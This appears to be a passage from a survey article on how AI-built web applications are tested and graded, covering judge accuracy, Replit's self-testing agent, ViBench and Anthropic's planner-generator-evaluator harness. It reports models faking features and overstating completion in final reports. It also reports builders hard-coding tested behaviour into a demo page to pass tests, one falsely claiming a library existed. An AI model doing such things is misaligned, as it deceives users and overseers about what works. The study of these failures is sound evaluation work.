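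The team combined the two kinds of grader by accepting a dynamic leaf if either one passed it. Agreement rose from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a gain of about eight pairs each. The rule can only turn fails into passes. If the errors in the 502 checks were independent, it would cut GPT-4.1's false fails from 10% to 3% but raise its false passes from 43% to 54%. Under the same assumption, requiring both graders to pass a leaf would lower false passes to 8% but fail 37% of working functions. The team didn't test this stricter rule, but it would probably be safer for training, since a model can exploit false passes.

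### Measurements from 2026

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are better at checking single requirements, and in RuVerBench GPT-5.4 scored within about a point of the human groups. Results on whole builds are more mixed.

In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with the human verdict on 83.5% of 726 pass-or-fail criteria. Two evaluators labeled each criterion independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. The judge also agreed with people in 13 of 15 pairwise comparisons, but 15 comparisons are too few to show whether it is better than the 2025 judges.

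In *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark for audiovisual websites, the model judge agreed with people on 69% to 82% of items, depending on the item type. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.34 to 0.63. The judge scored about 9 to 11 points lower than people on four of the six measures, so newer judges aren't necessarily lenient.

Ranking models remains much easier than comparing builds. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a judge used code and screenshots to grade eight models on 671 web tasks. With Qwen3.6-Max as the judge, its ranking of the models correlated at 0.905 with the human ranking, but it agreed with people on only 34.2% of the individual comparisons. Qwen3.7-Plus ranked the models less accurately, at 0.81, but agreed on up to 41.4% of the comparisons. One possible cause of the low agreement is that the judge often gave two builds equal scores when people preferred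 one. *WebCompass* (2026) reports correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between Claude Opus 4.5's scores and human scores on 200 samples, but a judge can correlate closely with people and still be consistently too generous.

Some newer designs give one judge both kinds of evidence instead of merging two verdicts. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model receives the request, the code and a record of an agent's use of each site. It can label a requirement as working, broken or unverifiable. With the third label, an agent that can't find a button no longer has to report the button as broken.

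### Trace2Eval, which tunes a judge to human grades

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the judge's instructions instead of testing judges as they are. They took 129 tasks from about 20,000 anonymized sessions with coding agents and restored each user's starting files, so some tasks extend an existing program instead of building a new one.

| | WebDevJudge | Trace2Eval |
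|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Which of two builds is better | A grade of 0, 1 or 2 on each of 11 qualities of one build |
| Criteria | A new rubric tree for each request | The same 11 qualities for every task |
| Evidence | Code and a first screenshot, or use of the page | Code and records of running the program, together |
| Judge's instructions | The same for every model | Revised repeatedly to match human grades |
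| Human reference | Labels by two experts with a rubric | Grades by a third annotator, who saw the first two annotators' grades |

Accuracy counts for 50% of the Trace2Eval score, code quality for 35% and user experience for 15%. The team first revised the human grading instructions until two annotators agreed well enough. It then gave the same instructions to the judge. The judge's grades did not match the human ones, so the team added detail about what evidence to look for and how serious a fault must be. The final comparison used 56 builds, with three independent runs of the judge on each.

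Shi and colleagues report that the judge reached human-level agreement on several qualities. In deciding whether a quality deserved a zero or a higher score, it matched the reference 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the human annotators. But if few builds get a zero, a judge that never gives one will also score highly on this measure. The kappa values they report are less favorable.

| Quality | The two humans with each other | Judge with the two humans | Humans with the reference | Judge with the reference |
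|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program runs | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| It does what the user asked | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Interface and interaction | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Architecture | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Useful extra features | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Robustness | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Weighted average of all 11 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The judge matches or nearly matches people on architecture and extra features, but it is far behind them in judging whether the program runs and whether users can operate it. Giving every build the same grade would also produce a kappa of zero for robustness.

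The comparison with the reference favors the humans, because the third annotator had read their grades. The first two columns avoid this problem, and there the judge's kappa is still less than half the humans'. Kappa also falls when nearly all builds deserve the same grade, which is why *LiveEvalBench* (2026) uses Gwet's AC1, designed for lopsided labels. That effect can't explain the whole gap, though, because the humans graded the same builds. The team doesn't mention a separate set of builds for the final test. If it revised the judge's instructions using the same 56 builds, agreement on new builds would probably be lower.

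The judge's scores were also slightly too high on the qualities that expose faked features. On the two-point scale, they were 0.16 points above the reference both for whether the program runs and for whether its data is genuine, and 0.12 points above for interaction.

### Whether the grades lead to better programs

Shi and colleagues also used the grades as feedback. Other models turned the judge's criticism into instructions, and the original model revised its work. Scores rose by an average of 10.05 points across 19 combinations of model and agent program. A second attempt with only the original request gained about 4.3 points, so the criticism helped more than a retry alone. But the same judge supplied the criticism and graded the revision, so some of the gain may come from changes that raise the judge's score without serving the user better.

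The published cases include real repairs. A finance application by GLM-5.3 had polished pages, but its summaries were fixed text and its expense form had no effect. After the feedback, the model connected the form to stored data and calculated the totals from that data. An online shop by MiniMax-M3 improved less. Its server gained working functions for products and orders, but the pages still sent requests to the wrong addresses, so customers couldn't navigate the shop.

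In another case, GLM-5.2 wrote a login service that did not compile. Its code was readable and efficient, so it got full marks for those two qualities and partial credit for several others. With the benchmark's weights, its grades work out to about 42%. The revised version compiled, answered login requests and received nearly full marks.

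## Replit's search for features that only look finished

Replit built a testing system to find faults like the one in the finance application, whose expense form had no effect. Replit's coding agent builds applications for people who don't write software. These customers can't read the code, and few will try every button before they start using the application.

Michele Catasta, Replit's president and head of AI, calls features that only look finished "painted doors" in *The Three Pillars of Autonomy* (2025), a conference talk. One of his examples is a button with no handler, so clicking it runs no code. Another is a page that shows invented data instead of records from the database. The server side can have the same gaps, which users are less likely to notice. *Enabling Agent 3 to Self-Test at Scale with REPL-Based Verification*, a December 2025 post on Replit's blog by his colleagues Zhong,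 Zhao and Carelli, uses the name "Potemkin interfaces", after the Russian statesman who, according to legend, lined Catherine the Great's route with painted house fronts.

### How common they are

Catasta reports that Replit's own evaluations found more than 30% of individual features broken when the agent first connected them. He adds that almost every application therefore has at least one broken feature. This follows if the faults are independent of each other. In an application with ten features, the chance that at least one is broken is

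1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

With five features, it is 83%. So the remark about applications may be an inference from the 30% and not a separate measurement.

Catasta didn't give the sample size, say which applications Replit tested, or explain who decided that a feature was broken. The 30% probably also includes obvious faults, such as a button that produces an error message. Replit had a reason to stress the problem, because the same talk presented the company's solution.

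Several teams without ties to Replit have counted similar faults. For *FlowCheck* (2026), a tool that helps people check the applications they request, researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build a speaker scheduler, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. For each application, the systems wrote a first version, added a feature, reorganized the code and then changed a feature. The researchers wrote down beforehand what each application should do and checked the code by hand after each of the four stages.

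| Who counted | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Features of its own agent's applications, when first connected | More than 30% broken |
| Kong and colleagues | 1,750 checklist items on 100 Lovable applications | 25.6% failed |
| Li and colleagues | 502 functions on generated pages | 44.4% did not work |
| Guo and colleagues | Web applications from 12 coding systems | 90.1% had at least one control that gave no response |
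| *FlowCheck* | 12 builds in four stages | 23 distinct failures, with at least one for every application and every system |

These results make Replit's figure believable, but they can't confirm it. For example, Kong's annotators kept asking for changes until an application had enough defects, which raised their percentage. Most of the counts also mix faked features with ordinary bugs. Li's team came closest to counting fakes. They found that the element did nothing in 35.9% of the broken functions, which is about 80 of the 502 functions, or 16%. This count leaves out fakes that respond, such as a form that reports success but stores nothing.

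### A tester that writes code as it goes

Replit's first agent relied on users to try the application and report what was wrong, but they didn't want to spend time testing. Agent 3, released in September 2025, tests its own work in a real browser. According to Replit (2025), it can work for up to 200 minutes without help.

When the main agent decides to test the application, it starts a second agent with a fresh context. The testing agent writes short programs with Playwright, a library for controlling a browser from code. It also sends requests to the application's server, reads the logs and checks the database. It uses screenshots only if all of these methods fail. It returns only its last finding to the main agent. Catasta says Replit split the work because a single agent became confused when its record mixed code changes with browser actions. Anthropic also uses a separate evaluator,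 which the next section describes.

The testing code runs in a REPL (short for read, evaluate, print, loop). This is a session that runs a piece of code, shows the result and waits for the next piece, while everything the earlier pieces created stays in memory. Suppose the agent tests build B, the shared task list from the introduction that has a plus sign where build A has an "Add task" button. It could proceed like this:

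1. It opens the page and has the code list all buttons and fields. It finds the sign-in panel, creates accounts for Ana and Ben, and signs in as Ana.
2. It lists the buttons again and finds a plus sign but no text field.
3. It clicks the plus sign, which opens a window with a text field and a "Save" button. It types "buy milk 4821" and saves.
4. It looks for "buy milk 4821" in the list, reloads the page and looks again.
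5. It opens a second browser session, signs in as Ben and looks for the task there.
6. It searches the database for the same text.
7. It signs Ana out and tries to sign in with her email address and a wrong password.

The number makes the task's name unique, so the agent can't mistake a leftover from an earlier test for the new task. Ana's page, Ben's page and the task's name stay in memory between steps. If a step fails, the page is still open at that point, so the agent can examine it and try another way.

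The published write-up of Catasta's talk includes a script for the same feature. It adds a task with the current time in its name, reloads the page and checks that the task is still there. But it looks for a field labeled "New task" and a button labeled "Add task", so it would stop on build B even though nothing is wrong there. An agent that has explored build B can write the script with the right labels. Replit can then rerun the script after every change to check whether the change broke anything that used to work.

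Vals AI, by contrast, dropped model-written scripts for Vibe Code Bench. One likely reason is that Vals AI has to grade whatever a model delivers, while Replit has its agent build applications that are easy to test. A script written from the finished code also has to predict how the page will behave, whereas Replit's tester can check the page after each step.

### Four fakes and five checks

The seven steps contain five checks. The table shows how they work on four versions of build B, each sound except for one fake. "Caught" means that the check correctly fails.

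| Fake | New task appears in the list | Task is there after a reload | Ben sees the task | Database contains the task | Wrong password is refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page keeps new tasks only in its own memory | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| The list always shows the same three invented tasks | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| "Task saved" appears, but nothing is saved | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
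| The sign-in form accepts any password | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The database check misses the invented tasks because this build does store "buy milk 4821", though its list never reads from the database. If the page instead keeps tasks only in its own memory, the database check catches the fault, but the screen looks right until someone reloads.

The first check catches the false "Task saved" message only if the tester looks for the task itself instead of accepting the message as proof.

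Reloading the page and trying a wrong password would catch all four. The other checks matter because a slightly different fake can pass the reload check. If the page keeps its tasks in the browser's permanent storage, they survive a reload, but Ben doesn't see them in his own browser. If the server keeps them in its working memory, Ben sees them too, and they disappear only when the server restarts. Of the five checks, only the database query catches that version.

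Some faults get past all five. For example, the sign-in form may refuse wrong passwords while the server sends the task list to anyone who requests it directly. To find this, the tester has to request the list directly without signing in.

Sound builds can also fail these checks if the tester is careless. Build B stores each list as a single document, so a query that expects a table of tasks will find nothing. Ben's page may need a reload before it shows Ana's task. If the request had been for private lists, Ben should not see the task at all, and a build with a privacy fault would pass the same check. A form that rejects everybody would pass the password check, so the tester must also confirm that the right password works.

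### Cost, speed and coverage

An agent that works from screenshots usually needs a model call for each action. Signing in takes five actions: clicking the email field, typing the address, clicking the password field, typing the password and clicking the button. A testing agent that writes code can do all five with one model call, and rerunning a saved script takes none.

*Introducing Agent 3* describes Replit's testing system as 3 times faster and 10 times more cost-effective than models that operate a computer from screenshots. In his talk a few months later, Catasta called it roughly an order of magnitude cheaper and faster. The two claims agree on cost, but the speedup in the talk is about three times larger. Neither source gives the models, the applications or the number of faults that each method found, so the cheaper tests might miss more faked features, which could cancel out the savings.

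A third kind of tester picks from a fixed menu of browser commands such as "click" and "fill in a form". Catasta estimates that such a menu might cover 99% of what people do on a page but miss the unusual rest, whereas a programming language lets a tester combine actions freely. Screenshots are still better for checking appearance, since code that reads the page's structure may not detect overlapping lines of text.

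Customers get a narrower version of the full method. According to Replit's documentation, *App Testing*, testing works only for web applications built in full-stack JavaScript or Streamlit, a Python toolkit. The cheapest mode leaves testing off, and customers pay for testing according to the effort it takes. The agent tests when it decides enough has changed, not after every message, so the same agent that may have left a feature unfinished also decides when to check it. The documentation advises customers whose tests miss something to name the important user flows, which addresses the problem of unwritten requirements that WebTestBench measured.

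Replit has given the share of features that are broken before testing, but Catasta gave no figure for after testing. The share that remains broken depends heavily on how many faults the tester misses. For example, an application might have ten features, each with a 30% chance of being broken, and a builder that repairs everything the tester reports. The browser agent in WebDevJudge passed 19% of broken functions. At that rate, 0.3 × 0.19 = 5.7% of features would stay broken, and 44% of applications would still contain at least one broken feature. If the tester passed only 1% of broken features, 3% of applications would.

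### ViBench

Replit's best evidence on its testing method comes from *ViBench*, a benchmark it published in 2026 with the investment firm Georgian. In the version presented at a conference that May, the tasks come from 15 applications and draw on records of what Replit's customers had built. In the post *Vibe Check*, Vaezipoor, a researcher at Georgian, says the team wrote a plain-English requirements document for each task, inspired by anonymized versions of the real applications, and left every technical decision to the model. The team then wrote test plans that describe what a user would do with the finished application, such as book a haircut or play a round of the party game Mafia.

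An automatic evaluator carries out the test plans. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's account, describes it as an agent that uses Playwright in a persistent notebook session and finds out step by step how the application works. It can simulate a lost connection, handle files and test applications in which several customers each have their own data. People give the evaluator its test plan, while the agent inside Replit's product decides for itself what to test, so the accuracy of one doesn't carry over to the other.

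*ViBench* reports that the evaluator agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps, or all but about 11. Chance can explain little of this agreement, since Cohen's kappa would still be about 0.94 if 90% of the steps worked. The result would be stronger if the experts tried the applications themselves, because people who review an evaluator's record of a test tend to reach the same conclusions.

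Even a 1% error rate in the evaluator matters when it grades whole applications. The main score, Pass@1, is the share of builds that are completely correct on the first try, so one wrongly failed step fails the whole build. (SaaSBench uses the same name for its share of points.) If a flawless build has to pass 30 steps and the evaluator has an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing each one, the build fails 26% of the time.

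Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest Pass@1 of the nine models in the study, at 45.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 41.9%. These percentages fit 48 and 44 correct builds out of 105, and a gap of four builds is too small to show which model is better. None of the four open-weight models got above 12%, and for some of them up to 40% of builds failed completely.

The benchmark also tests whether models can add a feature to an existing application. This was easier than building from scratch when the team supplied a sound program to extend, but seven of the nine models did worse when they had to extend their own earlier build. Faked features may be part of the reason. For example, if a task list keeps its tasks only in the page, nobody may notice until the user asks for an email about overdue tasks. Because the server has no tasks to look up, the model must repair the old feature first. ViBench's published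 results don't separate this cause from others.

Vaezipoor reports higher scores on the May 2026 leaderboard, which has 24 applications built from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of its tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5%. No number of correct applications out of 24 comes to 87.8%, so this figure probably isn't a Pass@1 and shouldn't be compared with the 45.7%.

Arya and Jain (2026) report more recent scores in *Partial Routing*, a study of how a strong model can hand parts of a job to a cheaper one. They score each application by averaging its test plans' scores. On ten applications, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.4 out of 100 in a single run. GLM 5.2 averaged 70.2 and MiniMax M3 averaged 46.9 over three runs, meant to even out differences between builds and between gradings.

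Arya and Jain also had a model judge score the two weaker models on each part of the work, using five other applications from ViBench. Both models got 7.2 out of 10 for page layout and styling. For server logic, GLM 5.2 got 7.1 and MiniMax M3 got 5.2. Both models scored lowest on the scripts that make a page respond to the user, with 5.8 and 4.2 respectively, although the researchers treat those two scores as uncertain. The pages from MiniMax M3, the cheaper model, therefore looked as good as GLM 5.2's but had weaker code behind them, and a user who saw only the pages could hardly tell which application was more reliable.

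### Who made the benchmark

Nineteen of ViBench's 20 authors work for Replit or Georgian. Georgian took part in Replit's funding round of about $250 million in August 2025 and led its $400 million round in March 2026, which valued the company at $9 billion. Vaezipoor writes that the research collaboration contributed to Georgian leading that round. Arya and Jain's study also comes from Georgian and discloses the investment in a footnote.

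Replit uses models from several companies, so it has no obvious reason to favor one in the ranking. It does gain from the 99% result, because the evaluator grew out of the same research as the testing system it sells. The benchmark is open source, so outsiders can repeat the human comparison. A repeat by a team without a stake in Replit would be more useful than another leaderboard.

Replit also uses ViBench to decide what to release, and runs it about ten times a week. According to ZenML, agents at Replit read records of failures in real use, propose changes to the coding agent and test them on the benchmark before engineers decide whether to ship them. ZenML warns that a tester with abilities similar to the builder's may miss the same faults. Some changes that did well in controlled tests made things worse for customers, so Replit also compares most new versions on live users.

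ViBench grades what a user can see. A task list app that stores tasks only in the server's memory could therefore pass, unless a test plan includes a server restart. Replit's testing agent can query the database, so it has a better chance of catching this flaw.

### Unfinished work and deliberate deception

None of the five checks shows why a feature is fake. In the build that displays "Task saved" but saves nothing, the model may have written the page first, meant to connect the database later and run out of time. If its closing message lists saving as still to do, it has described the unfinished work honestly. If the model writes that everything works, the report is false, but the model may have lost track of what was left to do. Catasta's explanation, the "laziness of frontier models" and results that they hallucinate, fits this case. It would be deception if the model had tried to connect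 the database, seen the attempt fail and then written the success message to hide the failure.

The application can be identical in all three cases. Telling them apart requires reading the record of the agent's work to see whether the model had evidence of the failure when it claimed success. Comments in the code can help, since "sample data for now" suggests a placeholder. Code that treats a tester differently from other users, such as a sign-in form that checks passwords only for the test account, would be strong evidence of deception. The counts in the first table aren't based on such records, so they don't show how many faked features are deliberate.

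Whether these features are faults also depends on the request. Invented tasks are appropriate if the user asked for a mock-up to show a client, and developers often leave a sign-in form open for convenience while they are building a program. Both are faults if the user believes the application is ready for real people and real data.

Most of the graders described so far give an honest build and a dishonest one the same score. A build that leaves out saving and says so fails the reload check, as does one that fakes saving. A weaker check that accepts the "Task saved" message gives the fake full marks and the honest build none. If those marks are also used as training rewards, the model can learn to fake features routinely, even if the first fake was only careless. The section on WebGen-Agent and WebWorld examines this risk.

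## Anthropic's separate evaluator for long application builds

Replit's coding agent decides when to call its tester. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a stricter arrangement in the post *Harness design for long-running application development*. Its evaluator grades every stage of a build and can send the work back. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* identifies the post's author as Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs.

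### Planner, generator and evaluator

Rajasekaran's system divides the work among three agents:

1. The planner turns a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. It has instructions to be ambitious about features but to leave out technical details, because an early technical mistake would carry over into everything that follows.
2. The generator builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and checks its own work before handing it over.
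3. The evaluator operates the running application through a browser, tests the server and the database, and grades the sprint.

The evaluator scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each has a minimum score, and a sprint that falls below any one of them fails. For example, if the minimum for functionality is 5 and the parking application gets 2 for functionality and 9 out of 10 for the other three, the sprint fails even though the average is 7.25.

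A false fail does less damage here than on a leaderboard, since it only adds another round of work. A false pass is more serious because it ends the search for the fault.

Because the specification leaves out details, the generator and the evaluator negotiate a contract before each sprint that defines what "done" means. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator objects to weak tests or missing cases, and the two exchange files until they agree. The contract for a game maker's level editor had 27 criteria.

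If neither agent thinks of double bookings, a sprint for the parking application can pass even if the application allows them. The agents may also fail to agree. *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (2026) reports a trial of a similar contract step on five tasks. On one of them, a dashboard, the agents still disagreed after three rounds, so the system went ahead without agreement.

### Four criteria for design

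The evaluator grew out of an earlier experiment with single web pages, in which Claude's designs worked but looked bland. Rajasekaran wrote four criteria and gave them to both the generator and the evaluator.

| Criterion | What it asks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Design quality | Do colors, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood? | Higher |
| Originality | Are there deliberate choices, or only stock components and typical AI patterns such as purple gradients over white cards? | Higher |
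| Craft | Are spacing, contrast and the hierarchy of type sound? | Lower |
| Functionality | Can users understand the page, find the main actions and finish their tasks? | Lower |

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so weighting them more heavily would have changed little. These weights suit a builder whose pages already work, but they would put too little emphasis on functionality for a model that often fakes features.

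Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator example designs with detailed scores, a fixed standard that WebDevJudge's judges lacked when they graded one build at a time. The examples kept the scores from drifting between rounds and brought them closer to his preferences. A high score therefore means a page suits his taste, which other people may not share.

Each page went through 5 to 15 rounds of criticism and revision, which took up to four hours. After each round, the generator could refine its design or start a new one. For a Dutch art museum, it had a polished dark landing page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded the page and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways between the galleries.

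### Why the builder should not grade itself

Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can show that the praise is wrong, but it also occurred in tasks with checkable results.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measures this leniency in code. Models rate the same code as more correct when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when they see it in a new conversation, especially if the code is wrong.

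When agents make false claims in their end-of-job reports, they also usually overstate what the work achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 false claims, 69.3% of the total, as overstatements. In one case, an agent was supposed to add a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. It changed one form, saw the program compile and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the page still used plain text fields.

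In *AgentSWE* (2026), where models build agents, nine final reports conflicted with the record of the work, and in all nine the model claimed to have finished. None of the 21 reports in which the model admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. An admission of unfinished work is therefore much more trustworthy than a claim of success.

Anthropic's evaluator starts with its own context and instructions. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), Ash Prabaker and Andrew Wilson of Anthropic say the team tried showing the evaluator the record of the generator's work but preferred a short, structured handoff. Seeing the generator's reasoning can lead the evaluator to share its mistaken confidence.

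### Tuning a lenient evaluator

A separate evaluator was still too generous at first. Rajasekaran watched it find real faults, dismiss them as unimportant and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. He read its logs for places where its judgment differed from his and changed its instructions to cover them. After several rounds he considered its grading reasonable, though it still missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features. He found tuning a separate evaluator much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

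He gives no before-and-after figures, but *The Verification Horizon* does for a similar evaluator. Alibaba's Qwen team used it to grade whole programs that models had written from a specification. It sometimes read the code without running it, repaired the builder's faults before grading, or excused failed tests. The team revised its instructions five times. After each revision, they measured how often it picked the program, out of up to four, that did best on the original project's tests.

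Accuracy rose from 57.9% after the first revision to 67.4% after the fourth. The fifth, which added long lists of forbidden commands, lowered it to 59.6%. These gains are uncertain because there were only 104 tasks, and the accuracy of one of the evaluator models varied by about 10 points between repeated runs. The average quality lost by choosing the wrong program didn't improve. It was 0.086 after the first revision and 0.089 after the fourth, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator picked the best program more often, but each mistake lost more quality on average.

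### A game maker that ignored the arrow keys

Rajasekaran tested the three-agent system against a single agent by giving both the same prompt, which asked for a 2D retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor for drawing characters and objects, and a mode for playing the game. Both used Claude Opus 4.5.

The single agent's application looked complete at first. It had the expected editors, and play mode showed the characters, a score and a health display. But the arrow keys and the space bar did nothing, because the code that defined the characters had no working connection to the code that ran the game.

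The three-agent system's planner expanded the same prompt into 16 features over ten sprints, including sound, animation and an assistant that designs levels. The resulting game was playable. The evaluator found faults that showed up only in use, such as a logic error that affected the delete key. It missed others, such as the player's character sinking into a platform after a jump and a wall too high to jump over that blocked one level.

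According to Prabaker and Wilson, this run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent's run. The single agent's run must therefore have cost less than $10. For the same money, the single agent could have made 20 attempts, or spent several more hours testing and repairing its first one.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the three-agent system had a longer specification and a division into sprints as well. The planner alone may explain the extra features. The evaluator is the most likely reason the game was playable, but a single agent told to play its own game might also have found that the arrow keys didn't work. In Vibe Code Bench, models that used the browser more while building scored higher.

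The post shows one pair of builds for this prompt. Rajasekaran designed the system and judged the results himself, knowing which build was which. Anyone would notice that the keyboard didn't respond, but his impression that the three-agent build was more polished would be stronger evidence if other people had compared the two without knowing which system made each.

### A music program with a fake recording button

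The newer Claude Opus 4.6 could work for longer without losing track, so Rajasekaran removed the sprints and had the evaluator test the application only after each full build. He then asked for a full-featured, browser-based digital audio workstation, a program for recording and mixing music. The run took about four hours and cost $124.

In its first report, the evaluator praised the design and the built-in assistant but noted that several core functions appeared in the interface without working, such as moving clips along the timeline. In the second round, it found that the recording button switched on and off without recording anything, the kind of faked feature that Replit's checks look for. The generator had tested its own work before the first report but missed these gaps.

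Rajasekaran composed a short piece by giving instructions to the assistant in the finished program. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could confirm that the controls responded but not whether the music was good. Prabaker and Wilson say the music was poor.

Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task exceeds what the builder does reliably alone. Opus 4.6 could manage many tasks that had needed checking with Opus 4.5, and the evaluator wasted money on those. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found something similar on programming problems. Reviewing its own draft helped OpenAI's Codex but not Claude Opus 4.7, which may already have caught most of the errors that a reviewer could find by reading. To decide when to use an evaluator, though, a developer has to know which tasks the builder can't do reliably, and those change with every new model.

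### When criteria guide and when they mislead

The generator saw the design criteria before it wrote any code. Even its first pages, made before it received any criticism, were better than pages made without the criteria.

The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" also pushed the pages toward one visual style, which Rajasekaran hadn't expected. That style may suit an art museum, but a parking application needs a clear map and large buttons. An evaluator that sees one page at a time can't detect this convergence, so it may judge each page original even if they all look alike.

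A criterion is useful guidance if the easiest way to satisfy it is to do what the user wants. When an easier way exists, the builder may take it. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) show this happening with tests that contain no errors. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a data table as a library of components that other developers can reuse. They graded the results with 222 browser tests, which ran on a demonstration page because a library has no page of its own.

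| | Without access to the tests | With access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | 6 | 12, of which 11 used the tests |
| Tests passed, of 222 | 148 to 189 | 221 or 222 in the 11 builds |
| Builds with part of the library missing or unused | 0 | 7 of the 11 |

The builders could see the names of the tests and which ones failed, but not the test code. In seven builds, they wrote at least some of the tested behavior directly into the demonstration page, which Ma and colleagues confirmed by disabling parts of the library. In one such build, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed, whereas the same change to a sound build broke 12 of them. Another build had no library at all, yet the builder described the library as implemented in its final report.

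Half of the builders with access to the tests had instructions to treat them as an aid, not the goal. Claude's three builds with these instructions were sound, but two of GPT-5.5's three were not. The third never ran the tests, kept its library intact and passed only 161. The builds without access were real libraries with gaps, so showing the tests improved the page's behavior but often ruined what the user had asked for.

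To detect this, a developer can hide some checks from the builder and see whether those results improve along with the visible ones. Anthropic's evaluator can look beyond the contract, but the post reports no hidden checks. There is one hint that a higher design score did not always mean a better page. Scores generally rose from round to round, and Rajasekaran usually found the later pages better overall, but he regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one.

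### Later tests of separate evaluators

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) ran a more controlled test with preregistered hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, along with its own tests. The same model then wrote more tests in a fresh context, first from the specification alone and then with the code. Sion and April planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services and counted how many each set of tests caught.

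| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh context | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh context | 85.1% |

Testing in a fresh context helped, but using a model from another company brought no further gain, at least in this one pairing. The gain came from a few of the 46 faults. The fresh context did better on 11, the builder did better on one, and they did equally well on 34. The builder's programs were all correct, so the study shows that a separate tester notices more faults, but not that it leads to better applications.

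False fails were a serious problem. If every test had to pass before release, the fresh-context tests would have blocked 14 of 15 correct programs. After the researchers corrected for a defect in their own software, the tests would still have blocked 8, although only 0.7% of the tests were wrong. In Anthropic's loop, such errors would send sound work back for revision. Sion and April found that the builder could reject false fails, and that no program became incorrect because of them.

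*Cross-Context Review* (2026) also found that reviewing work in a fresh session was more effective than reviewing it twice in the session that produced it. A second review in the original session brought no clear gain over a single one. The fresh-session and same-session reviews also differed in language, which may explain part of the difference in results.

Anthropic has since built a separate grader into a product. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the grader raised task success by up to 10 points over ordinary prompting, but gives no details of the test. The two specific results it reports are for text documents and slides.

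Trace2Eval provides the closest evidence on whole programs. In it, a judge's criticism improved the work more than an unguided second attempt did. Shi and colleagues report that some tasks got worse, and that criticism helped most when it named a concrete defect and a repair the builder could verify. They did not compare the judge with a builder criticizing itself. None of these studies had one model build the same applications with self-evaluation and with a separate evaluator, at equal cost, and then had people compare the results blind.

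## WebGen-Agent and WebWorld, which train models on these grades

Trace2Eval and Anthropic's system use a judge's criticism to improve one application without changing the model that built it. Training on grades changes the model, so it affects every application the model builds afterwards.

Developers train on grades in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the grade decides which builds to keep as examples, and the model learns to reproduce them. A fake build that gets past this filter adds one bad example to a fixed collection. In reinforcement learning, the grade is the reward, so low scores also make the model less likely to repeat what it did. The model keeps producing new attempts as it changes, so it has many chances to learn what the grader overrates.

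### WebGen-Bench and its 647 test cases

*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides training requests and a test. Forty doctoral students helped think up 10,152 website projects, and GPT-4o turned them into requests. The team set aside 101 for testing and, after removing near-duplicates, kept 6,667 for training. One test request asks for a platform where people list their skills and search for others, with a cornsilk background.

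Each test request has 4 to 11 test cases, which GPT-4o drafted and two doctoral students revised. A test case pairs an action with an expected result, such as searching for a particular skill and seeing only users who have it. A browser agent running on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B carries out the action and answers yes, partial or no. Accuracy is the share of yes answers plus half the share of partial ones. Separately, GPT-4o grades each site's appearance from 1 to 5.

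Three people tested the sites of three models by hand, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The agent matched their verdicts in 86.1% to 94.4% of test cases, depending on the model. Most test cases failed, which inflates the agreement, but kappa calculated from the published rates is still roughly 0.75 to 0.87.

The best system in the first study reached only 27.8% accuracy. Accuracy combines results on easy and hard requirements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running in the agent program Bolt.diy, scored 52.0% on test cases about design, such as colors, but 17.1% on those about functions.

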